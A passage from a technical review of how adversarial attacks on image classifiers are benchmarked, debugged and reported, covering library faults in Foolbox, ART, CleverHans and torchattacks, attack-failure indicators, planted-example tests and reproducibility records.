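The AAAI paper mentions five programming errors but describes only three, all of which cause crashes. The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes if any starting image fails to fool the model. The DeepFool attack in torchattacks stops with an indexing error if an image in the batch has a label equal to the number of classes. Foolbox's FMN for the L0 norm crashes while projecting the perturbation back into its budget. The FAB attack in torchattacks also crashes under the L1 norm because the code has no branch for it.

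A crash wastes the user's time but produces no number to publish. The DeepFool case may not be a fault in the usual sense. PyTorch numbers classes from 0, so the valid labels in a ten-class problem are 0 to 9, and an error message is a reasonable response to a label of 10.

Different defaults are harder to notice. The largest gap in the paper, 90.9% for the original Auto-PGD under L1 against about 26% for ART's, seems to come from one of them. ART runs the attack from five random starting points, while the original code and AdvLib use one. Extra restarts normally make an attack slower and, if anything, stronger, but in this benchmark they use up the passes meant for the budget search. The search has about 200 passes for each of its ten tries, and five restarts can take 1,000 on a single budget. The search for L1 starts at a budget of 10, so an attack that runs out of passes early is left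 with a large change as its best result. ART's version still fooled the models on 98.8% of the images when the size of the change didn't matter.

So the 26% does not mean that ART's Auto-PGD would overstate a model's robustness in an ordinary test with a fixed budget and no limit on passes. The restarts also may not explain the whole gap. Cinà and colleagues found the difference in restarts by reading the code, and they do not report a run of ART with one restart. ART's version used only about 1,180 of its 2,000 passes per image on average, so the limit cannot have stopped it on every image.

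Some attacks, including ART's C&W and the original FAB code, compute the gradients of two logits separately and subtract them. The gradient of a difference equals the difference of the gradients, so one backward pass through the logit difference would be enough. With the extra backward pass, a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes allows about 667 steps instead of 1,000. Without a limit, the attack produces the same adversarial examples but uses more computing time.

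On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% for L2 and 97% for L-infinity, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The pass limit can't explain this gap. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. This difference would affect ordinary users, because the loss changes which adversarial examples the attack finds at any budget, and users can't tell from the name Auto-PGD which loss is the default.

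But the loss is probably not the whole cause. On CIFAR-10, the original code did slightly better than AdvLib's under L-infinity, even though their losses differed in the same way. The paper is also inconsistent, because its ImageNet ranking under L2 lists the original code and AdvLib's as giving similar results, at 95.9%. Anyone who wants to rely on the gaps of about 60 points for L2 and 58 for L-infinity should first rerun the original code with the DLR loss.

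An implementation is most likely to mislead an ordinary user when it runs to the end and reports success but returns changes that are larger than necessary. Foolbox's FMN under L2 did this on the CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training and extra data augmentation, where it scored 48% against 96.4% for the original code. A researcher who published the median distance from Foolbox's version would have made that model look harder to fool than it is. The benchmark does not explain the gap.

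The C&W attack in torchattacks fixes the constant $c$ instead of searching for it and, as expected, performs worse than the CleverHans version. On the same model, with no limit on the size of the change, it fooled the network on 72.9% of images, compared with 99.2% for CleverHans. On another adversarially trained model, it fooled the network on every image, but its optimality was 44.8%, compared with 95.2% for CleverHans, because its adversarial examples were much further from the original images than necessary.

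### The 2025 follow-up and the leaderboard

*Evaluating the Evaluators* summarises the same runs for a wider audience. It argues that robustness tests will matter more as regulation such as the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and that a certificate based on a weak attack would be worthless. It names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the consistently strong attacks, and advises practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. It attributes Auto-PGD's 90.9% to AdvLib, while the AAAI paper attributes it to the original code. AdvLib's scores on the individual models average about 81%, which fits the AAAI paper's attribution better.

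The project also has a website with a leaderboard, which its organisers plan to keep updating. They store the distances from every run, so when someone submits a new attack, they only have to run that one and recompute the reference. An attack's score can therefore fall even if the attack has not changed, so leaderboard scores need to be dated. For example, if a new attack cut the reference area in the earlier example from 0.03 to 0.02, the score of 0.75 would drop to 0.045 / 0.07, or 0.64.

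On the site, Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest that the errors they found could lead to a complete re-evaluation of the state of the art, because faulty attacks may have inflated published results. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it measures attacks on nine models and doesn't rerun any published evaluation of a defence.

### Limits of the method

The reference is built from AttackBench's attacks, all of which use gradients. Only the targeted Auto-PGD aims for chosen wrong labels, trying several and keeping the best result. If a model's gradients misled all the attacks, the reference would be too weak and every attack would look better than it is. Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack would help, and Cinà and colleagues mention them as an extension, along with domains other than images.

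A single image that is hard to attack can also raise the score. The box extends to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the reference has fooled the model on every image, so if one image requires a perturbation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the box becomes three times as wide. In the example, the box's area grows to 0.27. If the areas under both curves barely change, the attack's optimality rises from 0.75 to (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.27 − 0.03), or 0.94. This may partly explain why FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, still scores 63%. A score of 90% does not mean that the attack finds 90% of the adversarial examples, and it cannot be converted into an error in robust accuracy at 8/255.

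Some of the low scores don't follow from the formula. With the usual batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the Auto-PGD in torchattacks made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for adversarial examples. The benchmark still counted it as successful on 5.2% of the images for the undefended network, which must have mislabelled them already. Its optimality on that network should be zero, but the benchmark gives 66%. When Cinà and colleagues ran the same code on one image at a time, it made about 800 forward passes per image and scored 98.5%, the best L-infinity result in that test. The cause could be how torchattacks handles batches or how the benchmark calls it. Either way, the 61.3% in the table doesn't measure the performance of the attack or its code, and scores for other implementations that often fail may also be too high.

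The organisers also wrote several of the attacks and one of the libraries they rank. Cinà and Pintor helped create σ-zero, Pintor helped create FMN, and Rony is the first author of DDN and started AdvLib. The same formula scores every attack and the code is public, so others can check the ranking. But people who know an implementation well are more likely to notice when it runs badly under the wrapper, and the torchattacks result shows how much difference that can make.

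## Tests that show an attack has failed

AttackBench can identify a weak attack by comparing it with other attacks on the same model. Researchers evaluating a new defence usually have no such comparison, so they have to look for signs of failure in their own attack's results.

### Checks on the scores

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, including Rauber and Brendel from the Foolbox group, list several checks that anyone can run on an attack's scores.

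A larger perturbation budget should never lower an attack's success rate. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so if success falls, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. DeepSec's results included such a drop.

An unbounded attack should succeed on every input, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve levels off above zero, the search is failing to find adversarial examples that exist at that budget.

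An iterative attack such as PGD should beat a one-step attack such as FGSM, because PGD can reach any point that FGSM can. If FGSM does better, the iterative attack often has a bug or a bad setting. Plotting the loss for a single image at each step helps find the cause. The loss should mostly rise, and if it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps, which should not improve the attack if it had already converged. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally need 100 to 1,000 steps, but one case took a million. Another check is trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random search breaks an image that the real attack could not, the real attack can be improved.

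These rules hold exactly only for a perfect search. When the budget grows, a real attack with random starts may fail on an image or two where it succeeded before, and this isn't a concern. A large violation shows that the attack is weak, but not how robust the model is.

### Ballot classifiers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found violations of all three main rules in networks that had no defence. The networks classify 40-by-50-pixel scans of ballot bubbles as marked or unmarked. The researchers trained them for the study and don't know of any voting machine that uses them.

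The attacks targeted 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that each network classified correctly. The table gives robust accuracy for two copies of ResNet-20 under attacks that used the cross-entropy loss. One copy was trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, and the other was also trained on artificial borderline marks.

| Training data | Attack | 4/255 | 32/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
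| With borderline marks | FGSM | 72.1% | 65.2% | 48.0% |
| With borderline marks | PGD | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| With borderline marks | Auto-PGD | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Clear bubbles only | FGSM | 100% | 92.4% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Auto-PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a perturbation budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any bubble image into any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero. PGD still failed on 166 of the 1,000 images for the first network and on all 1,000 for the second, even though one-step FGSM succeeded on every image there. Auto-PGD did worse on the first network as its budget grew.

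The 16.6% score means the unbounded attack failed, because such an attack must succeed on every input. Comparing the score with random guessing would have missed this. With two equally sized classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so 16.6% looks like a successful attack.

The cause was the saturated softmax described earlier. For one borderline mark, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The software rounded this to zero and the other probability to one, so the gradient vanished. Mahmood and colleagues found zero gradients at PGD's first step for 179 of 1,000 bubbles in the first network, close to the 166 on which PGD failed, and for all 1,000 in the second. Zero gradients should have stopped FGSM too, so the FGSM runs probably differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

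They then switched Auto-PGD to a logit-based loss they call DLR, though with only two classes they had to drop its denominator, which leaves the CW loss. This reduced the first network to 0% at every budget from 4/255 upwards. The second fell to 92.1% at 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255, but stayed at 100% at 8/255 under both losses. Although the cross-entropy attack had failed completely on the second network, its score at 8/255 was as good an estimate as the better attack's.

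### Six indicators of attack failure

The checks above compare final scores. Pintor and colleagues proposed six indicators that are based mostly on the attack run itself and suggest a likely cause of the failure.

| Indicator | What it computes for an image | When it flags a failure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient of the loss at the original image | the gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | BPDA, or logits in place of the softmax output |
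| Unstable predictions | how much the loss varies very close to the image | the average relative change is at least 10% | average the gradient over random draws |
| Silent success | the model's answer at every step | an earlier point fooled the model but the returned one does not | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | how much the best loss improved in the last 10 steps | at least 1% of the total improvement | more steps or larger ones |
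| Transfer failure | the answers of the attacked model and the full defence | the image fools only the attacked model | attack the full defence, with a suitable loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the result of the attack without a budget | the attack fails | change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a formula. For unstable predictions, the evaluator draws $s=100$ random points within a radius of 0.001 of the image and compares their losses $L_i$ with the loss $L_0$ at the image:

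$$V=\min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\;1\Big)$$

$V$ averaged about 0.02 for an undefended network and 0.0006 for an adversarially trained one. It averaged 0.41 for the k-WTA network and 1.0 for the defence with random input transformations. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the first two models from the last two. Pintor and colleagues chose a low one because they consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm.

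For incomplete optimisation, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss that the attack has reached by step $i$ of $n$:

$$D=\frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}$$

If the best loss rises from 0.5 to 2.5 over 100 steps and is 2.4 after step 90, the last ten steps account for 0.1 of the 2.0 gain. $D$ is then 5%, so the attack should run longer. When an attack has only ten steps, the last ten are the whole run, so $D$ is 100% whenever the attack makes any progress. This happened with the ensemble by Pang and colleagues, whose evaluation used ten steps.

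The evaluator applies the fixes in a set order.

1. Choose an attack, its settings and the test images.
2. Check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images, and fix any problem before going further.
3. Run the attack on all the images.
4. Check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. Apply the fixes and repeat the attack on the affected images.
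5. If none of these explains why the attack still fails, run it without a budget on about ten images. If it fails on any of them, change the loss.

The gradient check comes first because an attack that follows zero or random gradients wastes computing time, and the evaluator learns little from whether it converges. Code can apply some fixes automatically, such as returning the best point the attack found. Choosing a better loss or adapting the attack to a defence still takes a person who understands the defence.

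The indicators flagged all seven original defence evaluations that Pintor and colleagues already expected to be flawed. They flagged neither of the two evaluations that the researchers considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. These results are encouraging, but they are not an independent test because the researchers used the same models to set the thresholds.

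### Neural rejection

Deep neural rejection was the only one of those seven defences that nobody had broken before. It trains support vector machines on the outputs of several layers of a network and combines them into a score for an extra "reject" class. An attack succeeds only if the input gets a wrong label and is not rejected.

The original evaluation used 50 steps of unsigned PGD, which left robust accuracy at 75%. The incomplete-optimisation indicator flagged all 100 images, and the attack without a budget failed on all ten images tried. The search moved too slowly and sometimes got stuck in the reject class, where the gradients did not help it find a wrong label. Pintor and colleagues ran more steps and changed the attack to keep the search out of the reject class, which cut robust accuracy to 3%. They made both changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

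Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, the weaker of its two losses on this defence, also failed on two of the ten images when the perturbation size was unlimited.

### Six published models

Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six models from recent defence papers, using 100 test images and a budget of 8/255. Only the unconstrained attack indicator flagged a failure, and it did so for all six models. The table gives the results with the cross-entropy and DLR losses.

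| Defence by | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, DLR | Unconstrained failures, cross-entropy | Unconstrained failures, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 90% | 90% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59% | 55% | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 62% | 57% | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | 62% | 59% | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Ding and colleagues | 47% | 49% | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
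| Rebuffi and colleagues | 64% | 65% | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations are unreliable. The attacks did fail, because an adversarial example always exists when the perturbation size is unlimited. But these failures don't show that the attacks missed any adversarial examples within 8/255. An unconstrained search goes far from the original image, where the loss may be flat even if it is smooth close to the image. The second ballot network shows that an attack can fail at 255/255 and still give a good estimate at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues didn't attack the six models again with a different loss, so they have no lower scores to compare with the published ones.

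The settings of the unconstrained attack could also explain some failures. According to the pseudocode, the attack keeps its step size and number of steps and skips the projection. Ten steps of 0.003, as in the ensemble's original evaluation, can move a pixel by only 0.03, so removing a budget of 0.031 makes no difference. Auto-PGD normally sets its first step to twice the budget, which is undefined without a budget, and the paper doesn't specify what replaced it. The adversarially trained model that passed was attacked with ordinary PGD using 100 steps of 0.03, enough to cross the whole pixel range three times.

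The result for Stutz and colleagues is the most suspect. The attack failed on all ten images, and a robust accuracy of 90% would be almost 19 points above the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2024. The other five models are on RobustBench, which also runs FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack, so their published scores don't depend on Auto-PGD alone. For those five, the indicator is a good reason to try another loss but weak evidence that the scores are far off.

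### Planting adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying any new attack on a deliberately insecure model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022), which Carlini co-wrote, turned this idea into a test that anyone can run on an existing defence. The test plants an adversarial example near each image and checks whether the attack finds one.

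1. Draw 999 random points around the image, leaving a gap of 5% of the budget between them and the edge of the allowed region. Then draw one point from a corner of that region, where every pixel has changed by exactly ε.
2. Run the original image and all these points through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes that separates the corner point from all the others. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image. Scale the weights so that the logits cover the same range as the original model's.
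4. Run the defence's original attack on the new model, and record whether it finds a change within the budget that switches the answer.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so an adequate attack should find it or another adversarial example. An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

The test is useless if the new model gives the wrong answer over so much of the allowed region that a handful of random guesses will find an error. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore put the decision boundary 99.9% of the way from the nearest other point to the corner point, measured in the outputs of the second-to-last layer. They also ran a random attack with 400 guesses per image as a baseline. An attack's score is meaningful only if it is much better than this baseline.

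Results on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues show that the test can distinguish weak attacks from strong ones. The defence had 32.32% robust accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD succeeded less often, while FAB found an adversarial example every time.

For defences with a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything in the new problem. The inverted version reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find an example that the detector would normally reject.

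### Results of the planted-example test

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images for each, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Earlier work had already broken 9 of those 11 defences, but not the other 2.

The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence found a planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. After this was fixed and the number of PGD steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example for every image, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

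Yang and colleagues had tested their detector with an attack that was not designed to evade it. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack, designed to fool the classifier and evade detection at the same time, scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack aimed away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. This bug has no effect in the test because the two-class model never mislabels the original image, so the predicted and true labels are always the same. In the evaluation of a defence by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images. It was still too easy with 9,999 random points instead of 999.

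Four of the 13 stronger attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues used for comparison also failed the test, scoring below 95%, although each had greatly reduced the defence's robust accuracy. A better attack might well reduce that accuracy further, so a failed test is still informative. But all 13 defences were much weaker than claimed, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model.

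Evaluators can adjust the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing its success rate with the random attack's. Someone who wants a defence to look good could keep making the test easier until a poor attack passes. Readers can spot this only if the evaluator also publishes the random attack's success rate. The standard version requires a linear last layer, so defences that classify in another way need their own variant.

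### What passing every test leaves unproved

An attack can pass all these tests and still miss adversarial examples. The planted-example test changes the model's last layer, and the real model's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing this test as a necessary condition but don't claim it is sufficient. The indicators cover only failures researchers already know about. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can find bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

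Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, fails some. Pintor and colleagues cite work by Popovic and colleagues in which evaluations that followed such guidelines still overestimated robustness.

Most of the tests also detect only attacks that find too few adversarial examples. The first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a bug that let the budget grow with every round, which would have made the attack look stronger in the checks on scores. Success would have risen with the budget, and the iterative attack would easily have beaten FGSM. The six indicators don't measure the size of the change either. The planted-example test could expose such a bug because it counts only changes within the budget,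 provided that its code measures each change from the original image.

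## What must be recorded to reproduce a result

Applying these tests to a published figure requires rerunning the attack that produced it. A sentence such as "47% under PGD at 8/255" leaves most of the attack unspecified. The table lists what determines a robustness figure and how omitting each item from a paper can affect the figure.

| Item | How the figure can change without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Retraining from the same code gives a different network with its own score. |
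| Test images | Near a score of 50%, two random samples of 1,000 images typically differ by about two points. |
| Preprocessing | A budget in normalised units can leave the attack less than a quarter of its intended budget. |
| Norm and budget | Rounding 8/255 to 0.03 shrinks the budget by 4%. |
| Attack | The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. |
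| Library version | A correction between two releases can make the attack stronger. |
| Settings that differ from the default | With 100 steps instead of 10, the ensemble by Pang and colleagues fell from 48% to 0%. |
| Random seeds | Other starting points break slightly different images. |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can remove the gradient or flip a label near the decision boundary. |
| Stopping rule | On the k-WTA network, returning the last point hid successes on 23% of the images. |

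### Recording what ran

The settings in a researcher's script can differ from the ones the attack used. ART's `set_params` method has raised an error for unknown settings only since version 1.16.0, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases*. In earlier versions, someone who typed `max_iters` instead of `max_iter` would presumably have published the new number of steps even though the attack ran with the old one. Printing the values from the attack object after the run is safer.

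ART's own log had a fault too. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.1* lists a correction to the metadata that AutoAttack returns. The developers had left out the `f` prefix that makes Python insert variables' values into a string, so the log apparently contained the variables' names instead of their values.

Other settings belong to the wrapper around the model. In ART, as Nicolae and colleagues describe it, these include the pixel range, the normalisation and any defences, so a full list of the attack's arguments does not include them. Foolbox attacks have checked that images lie within the wrapper's declared range only since version 3.3.3, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. Earlier releases in the 3 series would have let a user attack normalised images with the range declared as 0 to 1.

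Recording each image's position in the test set would show whether an evaluation used as many distinct images as reported. According to IBM Research's release notes, the PyTorch and MXNet data generators in ART returned the same first batch on every call until version 1.4.3. An evaluator who drew 78 batches of 128 images would have reported a score on about 10,000 images after testing only 128 distinct ones. For a score near 50%, the standard error would be 4.4 percentage points instead of 0.5.

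The number of restarts usually matters more than the seed. If one run of PGD has a 50% chance of fooling the model on each of 200 images in a test set of 1,000, a single run leaves about 100 of them correctly classified. That count varies by about 7 depending on the seed, which changes robust accuracy by 0.7 points. Five runs leave only about 6, which lowers robust accuracy by more than nine points compared with one run. Omitting the number of restarts from a paper therefore creates much more uncertainty about the result than omitting the seed.

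A fixed seed may not repeat a run exactly, because some GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies between runs. Foolbox's developers warned in the release notes for version 1.4.0 that even a deterministic model can change its prediction very close to the decision boundary, which is where minimum-norm attacks place their adversarial images.

Precision also determines when a saturated softmax stops the search. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero at a logit lead of about 104 in 32-bit floating point and about 17 in 16-bit. The PGD code in CleverHans 3 clips each image a second time because subtracting the original image and adding it back can introduce small rounding errors.

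An attack's name may not specify how the attack computes each step. In a GitHub issue, a CleverHans user asked whether the library's PGD wrongly skipped the gradient scaling used in the code from Mądry's lab. Someone replied that CleverHans follows the strict textbook definition. In an L2 attack, the scaling determines how far each step moves, so the record should state the scaling used.

### The CleverHans rules and version numbers

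The CleverHans report of 2018 has one section on reporting results and another on version numbers. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, asks researchers to follow four rules:

1. Use a released version of the library.
2. Use the latest version or, when comparing with an earlier publication, the version used there.
3. Name the attack.
4. Report every configuration variable that affects how the attack behaves.

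CleverHans's example of how to report a benchmark gives version 4.0.0, FGSM, a max-norm budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 71.3%. That is nearly enough to reproduce an FGSM result, but it leaves out the pixel range and the model attacked. The same details would not define a PGD attack, because CleverHans 4 has no default step size or number of steps.

The second rule makes two scores comparable, but if the older version of the code had a weak attack, both models look more robust than they are. Rerunning the older model with the newer code avoids this if the model's weights are still available.

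CleverHans uses semantic versioning, which gives each release three numbers. Developers raise the first when users' existing code may stop working, the second when they add functions and the third when they fix bugs. The numbers therefore indicate whether existing code will still run, but an attack can become stronger without any change to its interface.

CleverHans 3.0.0 changed both the interface and the attacks. Its release notes, which Safety collects, attribute the new first number to the interface changes. They also say that many attacks had become stronger and warn against comparing 2.x results with 3.x results. Version 3.0.1 changed only the last number, but it corrected PGD's budget argument and SPSA's threshold for stopping early. A paper that cites "CleverHans 3.0" therefore does not identify which PGD it used. For the same reason, matching only the first two numbers, as Foolbox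 advises, is not enough.

### What older results mean after a correction

The notes to CleverHans 3.0.1 do not describe the fault in PGD's budget argument. An older score is still a valid upper bound if the attack's budget was too small, but it may not be if the budget was too large. Checking a PGD score from 3.0.0 therefore requires a new run, or saved images whose changes a reader can measure. The SPSA fault is easier to interpret, because stopping too early would leave images unbroken and raise the score, while stopping too late would only waste queries.

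ART 1.14.0 introduced a new cross-entropy loss for Auto-PGD, with the model's predictions and the true labels in the wrong order. Version 1.14.1 corrected this, as Trusted-AI records. The two arguments are not interchangeable. If PyTorch's cross-entropy function receives a ten-class label, written as a one and nine zeros, in place of the scores, and the logits $z$ in place of the label, it returns

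$$1.46\,z_y+2.46\sum_{i\ne y}z_i$$

An attack that maximises this sum aims to raise every logit, including that of the true class $y$, regardless of which is highest. It is unclear from the notes whether ART computed exactly this, but any such swap would have weakened the search. Scores from 1.14.0 are still upper bounds, though probably loose, and should not appear beside scores from 1.14.1.

Foolbox 2.3.0 corrected the settings of the C&W attack. C&W is a minimum-norm attack, so the distances reported by earlier versions may be too large. The release notes do not include the size of the effect.

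Users of torchattacks have reported faults that may or may not be real. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Harry24k/adversarial-attacks-pytorch issues and pull requests*, an undated copy of the issue list, includes open reports of a wrong random start in L2 PGD, an error in the C&W loss, and an FGSM attack that alters images at a budget of zero. Anyone can check any library for the last kind of fault by testing whether accuracy under attack at a budget of zero equals accuracy without an attack.

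### The state of the libraries in October 2026

Of the four libraries, only ART has had a release in the past two years.

| Library | Latest release | Frameworks | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 3.3.4, March 2024 | tested with PyTorch 1.10.1, TensorFlow 2.6, JAX 0.2.17 | no commits in the year before Ecosyste.ms' check, 29 open issues |
| CleverHans | 4.0.0, July 2021 | tested with PyTorch 1.7, TensorFlow 2.4, JAX 0.2 | no commits in the year before Ecosyste.ms' check, 45 open issues |
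| ART | 1.20.1, July 2025 | TensorFlow 2, Keras, PyTorch and libraries for conventional models | latest release 15 months ago |
| torchattacks | 3.5.1, October 2023 | PyTorch | no release for three years |

Most users encounter EagerPy only as a dependency of Foolbox. Rauber and colleagues' package files for Foolbox require EagerPy 0.30.0 or newer and allow any version of NumPy and SciPy. A fresh installation of Foolbox 3.3.4 can therefore combine attack code from 2024 with much newer numerical libraries. Foolbox's documentation is not a reliable record of versions either. Its PyPI page lists JAX 0.2.517 among the tested versions, but the test files list 0.2.17, so 0.2.517 is probably a typo.

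An unmaintained library has the advantage that its latest release stays the same. "CleverHans 4.0.0" has meant the same code for five years. But its developers tested it with Python 3.6, which no longer receives security fixes, and old builds of PyTorch may not run on new GPUs. Someone repeating a 2021 evaluation may have to choose between rebuilding the old environment and running the attack in one its developers never tested.

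Known faults also stay in the package that people install. When torchattacks' issue list was copied, one contributor's proposed changes had been open for 11 months. They included corrections to C&W, a version of C&W that searches for the constant $c$, and a version of PGD that stops early. A researcher who knows about a proposed fix may apply it privately, and then "torchattacks 3.5.1" no longer identifies the code that ran.

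Active maintenance can also make results harder to reproduce. ART 1.20.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for those frameworks (NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*). Rerunning one of those attacks requires older versions of both ART and the framework. Many people install older versions. In a recent quarter, 1.20.1 accounted for only 62.8% of ART downloads, though the count includes automated installations.

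When one library calls another, as SecML-Torch can call Foolbox for PGD, users need to record the versions of both. The most reliable way to do this is to publish either a file listing the exact version of every installed package or a container, which stores a copy of the whole software environment.

### An example record

This record describes an invented evaluation with Foolbox.

```yaml
result:
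  robust accuracy: 47.2% (472 of 1,000 images)
  accuracy without attack: 84.1% (841 of 1,000 images)
  attack success rate: 43.9% (369 of those 841)
model:
  weights: resnet18_at.pt, SHA-256 in checksums.txt
  mode: evaluation, deterministic
  output: logits
data:
  images: CIFAR-10 test set, positions 0 to 999
  pixel range: 0 to 1
  normalisation: inside the wrapper
  mean: [0.4914, 0.4822, 0.4465]
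  std: [0.2470, 0.2435, 0.2616]
attack:
  name: LinfPGD, untargeted, with true labels
  norm and budget: L-infinity, 8/255
  loss: cross-entropy
  step size: 2/255 (default is budget/30)
  steps: 100 (default is 40)
  random start: yes
  restarts: 5, through the repeat method, torch.manual_seed 0
  batch size: 100
  stopping rule: all 100 steps, last point returned
  scoring: broken if any of the 5 runs fools the model
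software:
  attack code: Foolbox 3.3.4, EagerPy 0.30.0
  framework: PyTorch 1.10.1, CUDA 11.3
  other: Python 3.8, NumPy 1.18.1
  precision: 32-bit
  hardware: one NVIDIA V100
checks:
  budget of zero: 841 of 1,000 correct
  200 steps: 471 of 1,000 correct
  largest change in saved images: 0.0313726
files:
  adversarial examples: x_adv.npy, 32-bit floats
  script: evaluate.py, commit 4e1b7a0
```

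The SHA-256 checksum is a short code computed from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The record includes the batch size because the seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, while the batch size and the order of the images determine which starting point each image gets.

In Foolbox 3, the `repeat` method reruns PGD from new starting points and keeps the best result for each image. The record has to state the number of runs, because a plain call makes only one. Doubling the steps made the attack succeed on only one more image, which suggests that it had nearly converged but does not rule out a stronger attack with a different loss.

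### Publishing the adversarial examples

A reader can use the saved images to check the 369 successes without Foolbox, a seed or an old version of PyTorch's attack code. Running the model once on the altered images takes a thousand forward passes, compared with about half a million steps for the five runs. At 32-bit precision, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images take up about 12 megabytes, and 5,000 ImageNet images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels take up about 3 gigabytes.

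The reader still needs the model's weights, and opening a stranger's weights file is risky because it can contain Python objects that run code as they load. PyTorch can refuse to load these objects, but releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* reports that one component of ART doesn't use that option. It rates the flaw as critical and lists every version up to 1.20.1 as affected. The component loads models for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters, so the flaw does not affect ordinary calls to an attack. Storing the adversarial examples as plain numerical arrays avoids this risk for the examples file.

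For the other 472 images, the saved file contains only points that did not fool the model. A reader can recompute the published 47.2% from them, but has to attack the 472 images again to find out whether a better attack would have lowered it. The file reduces that work, since the reader can skip the 369 broken images and the 159 that the model mislabelled from the start.

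## What re-evaluation did to published robustness claims

Researchers who doubt a published robustness figure usually re-test the defence with an adaptive attack. They design the attack with full knowledge of how the defence works and keep to the perturbation budget its designers chose. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples this way in 2017, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Two studies, in 2018 and 2020, re-tested defences that had already passed peer review at leading conferences.

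### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. They excluded two that offered mathematical proofs, which left nine. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Because they tested every eligible paper, seven out of nine is a fair estimate of how often such claims failed at that conference.

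The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the seven. Thermometer encoding appears twice because its designers also combined it with adversarial training.

| Defence | Dataset | Designers' evaluation | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, normally trained network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
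| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
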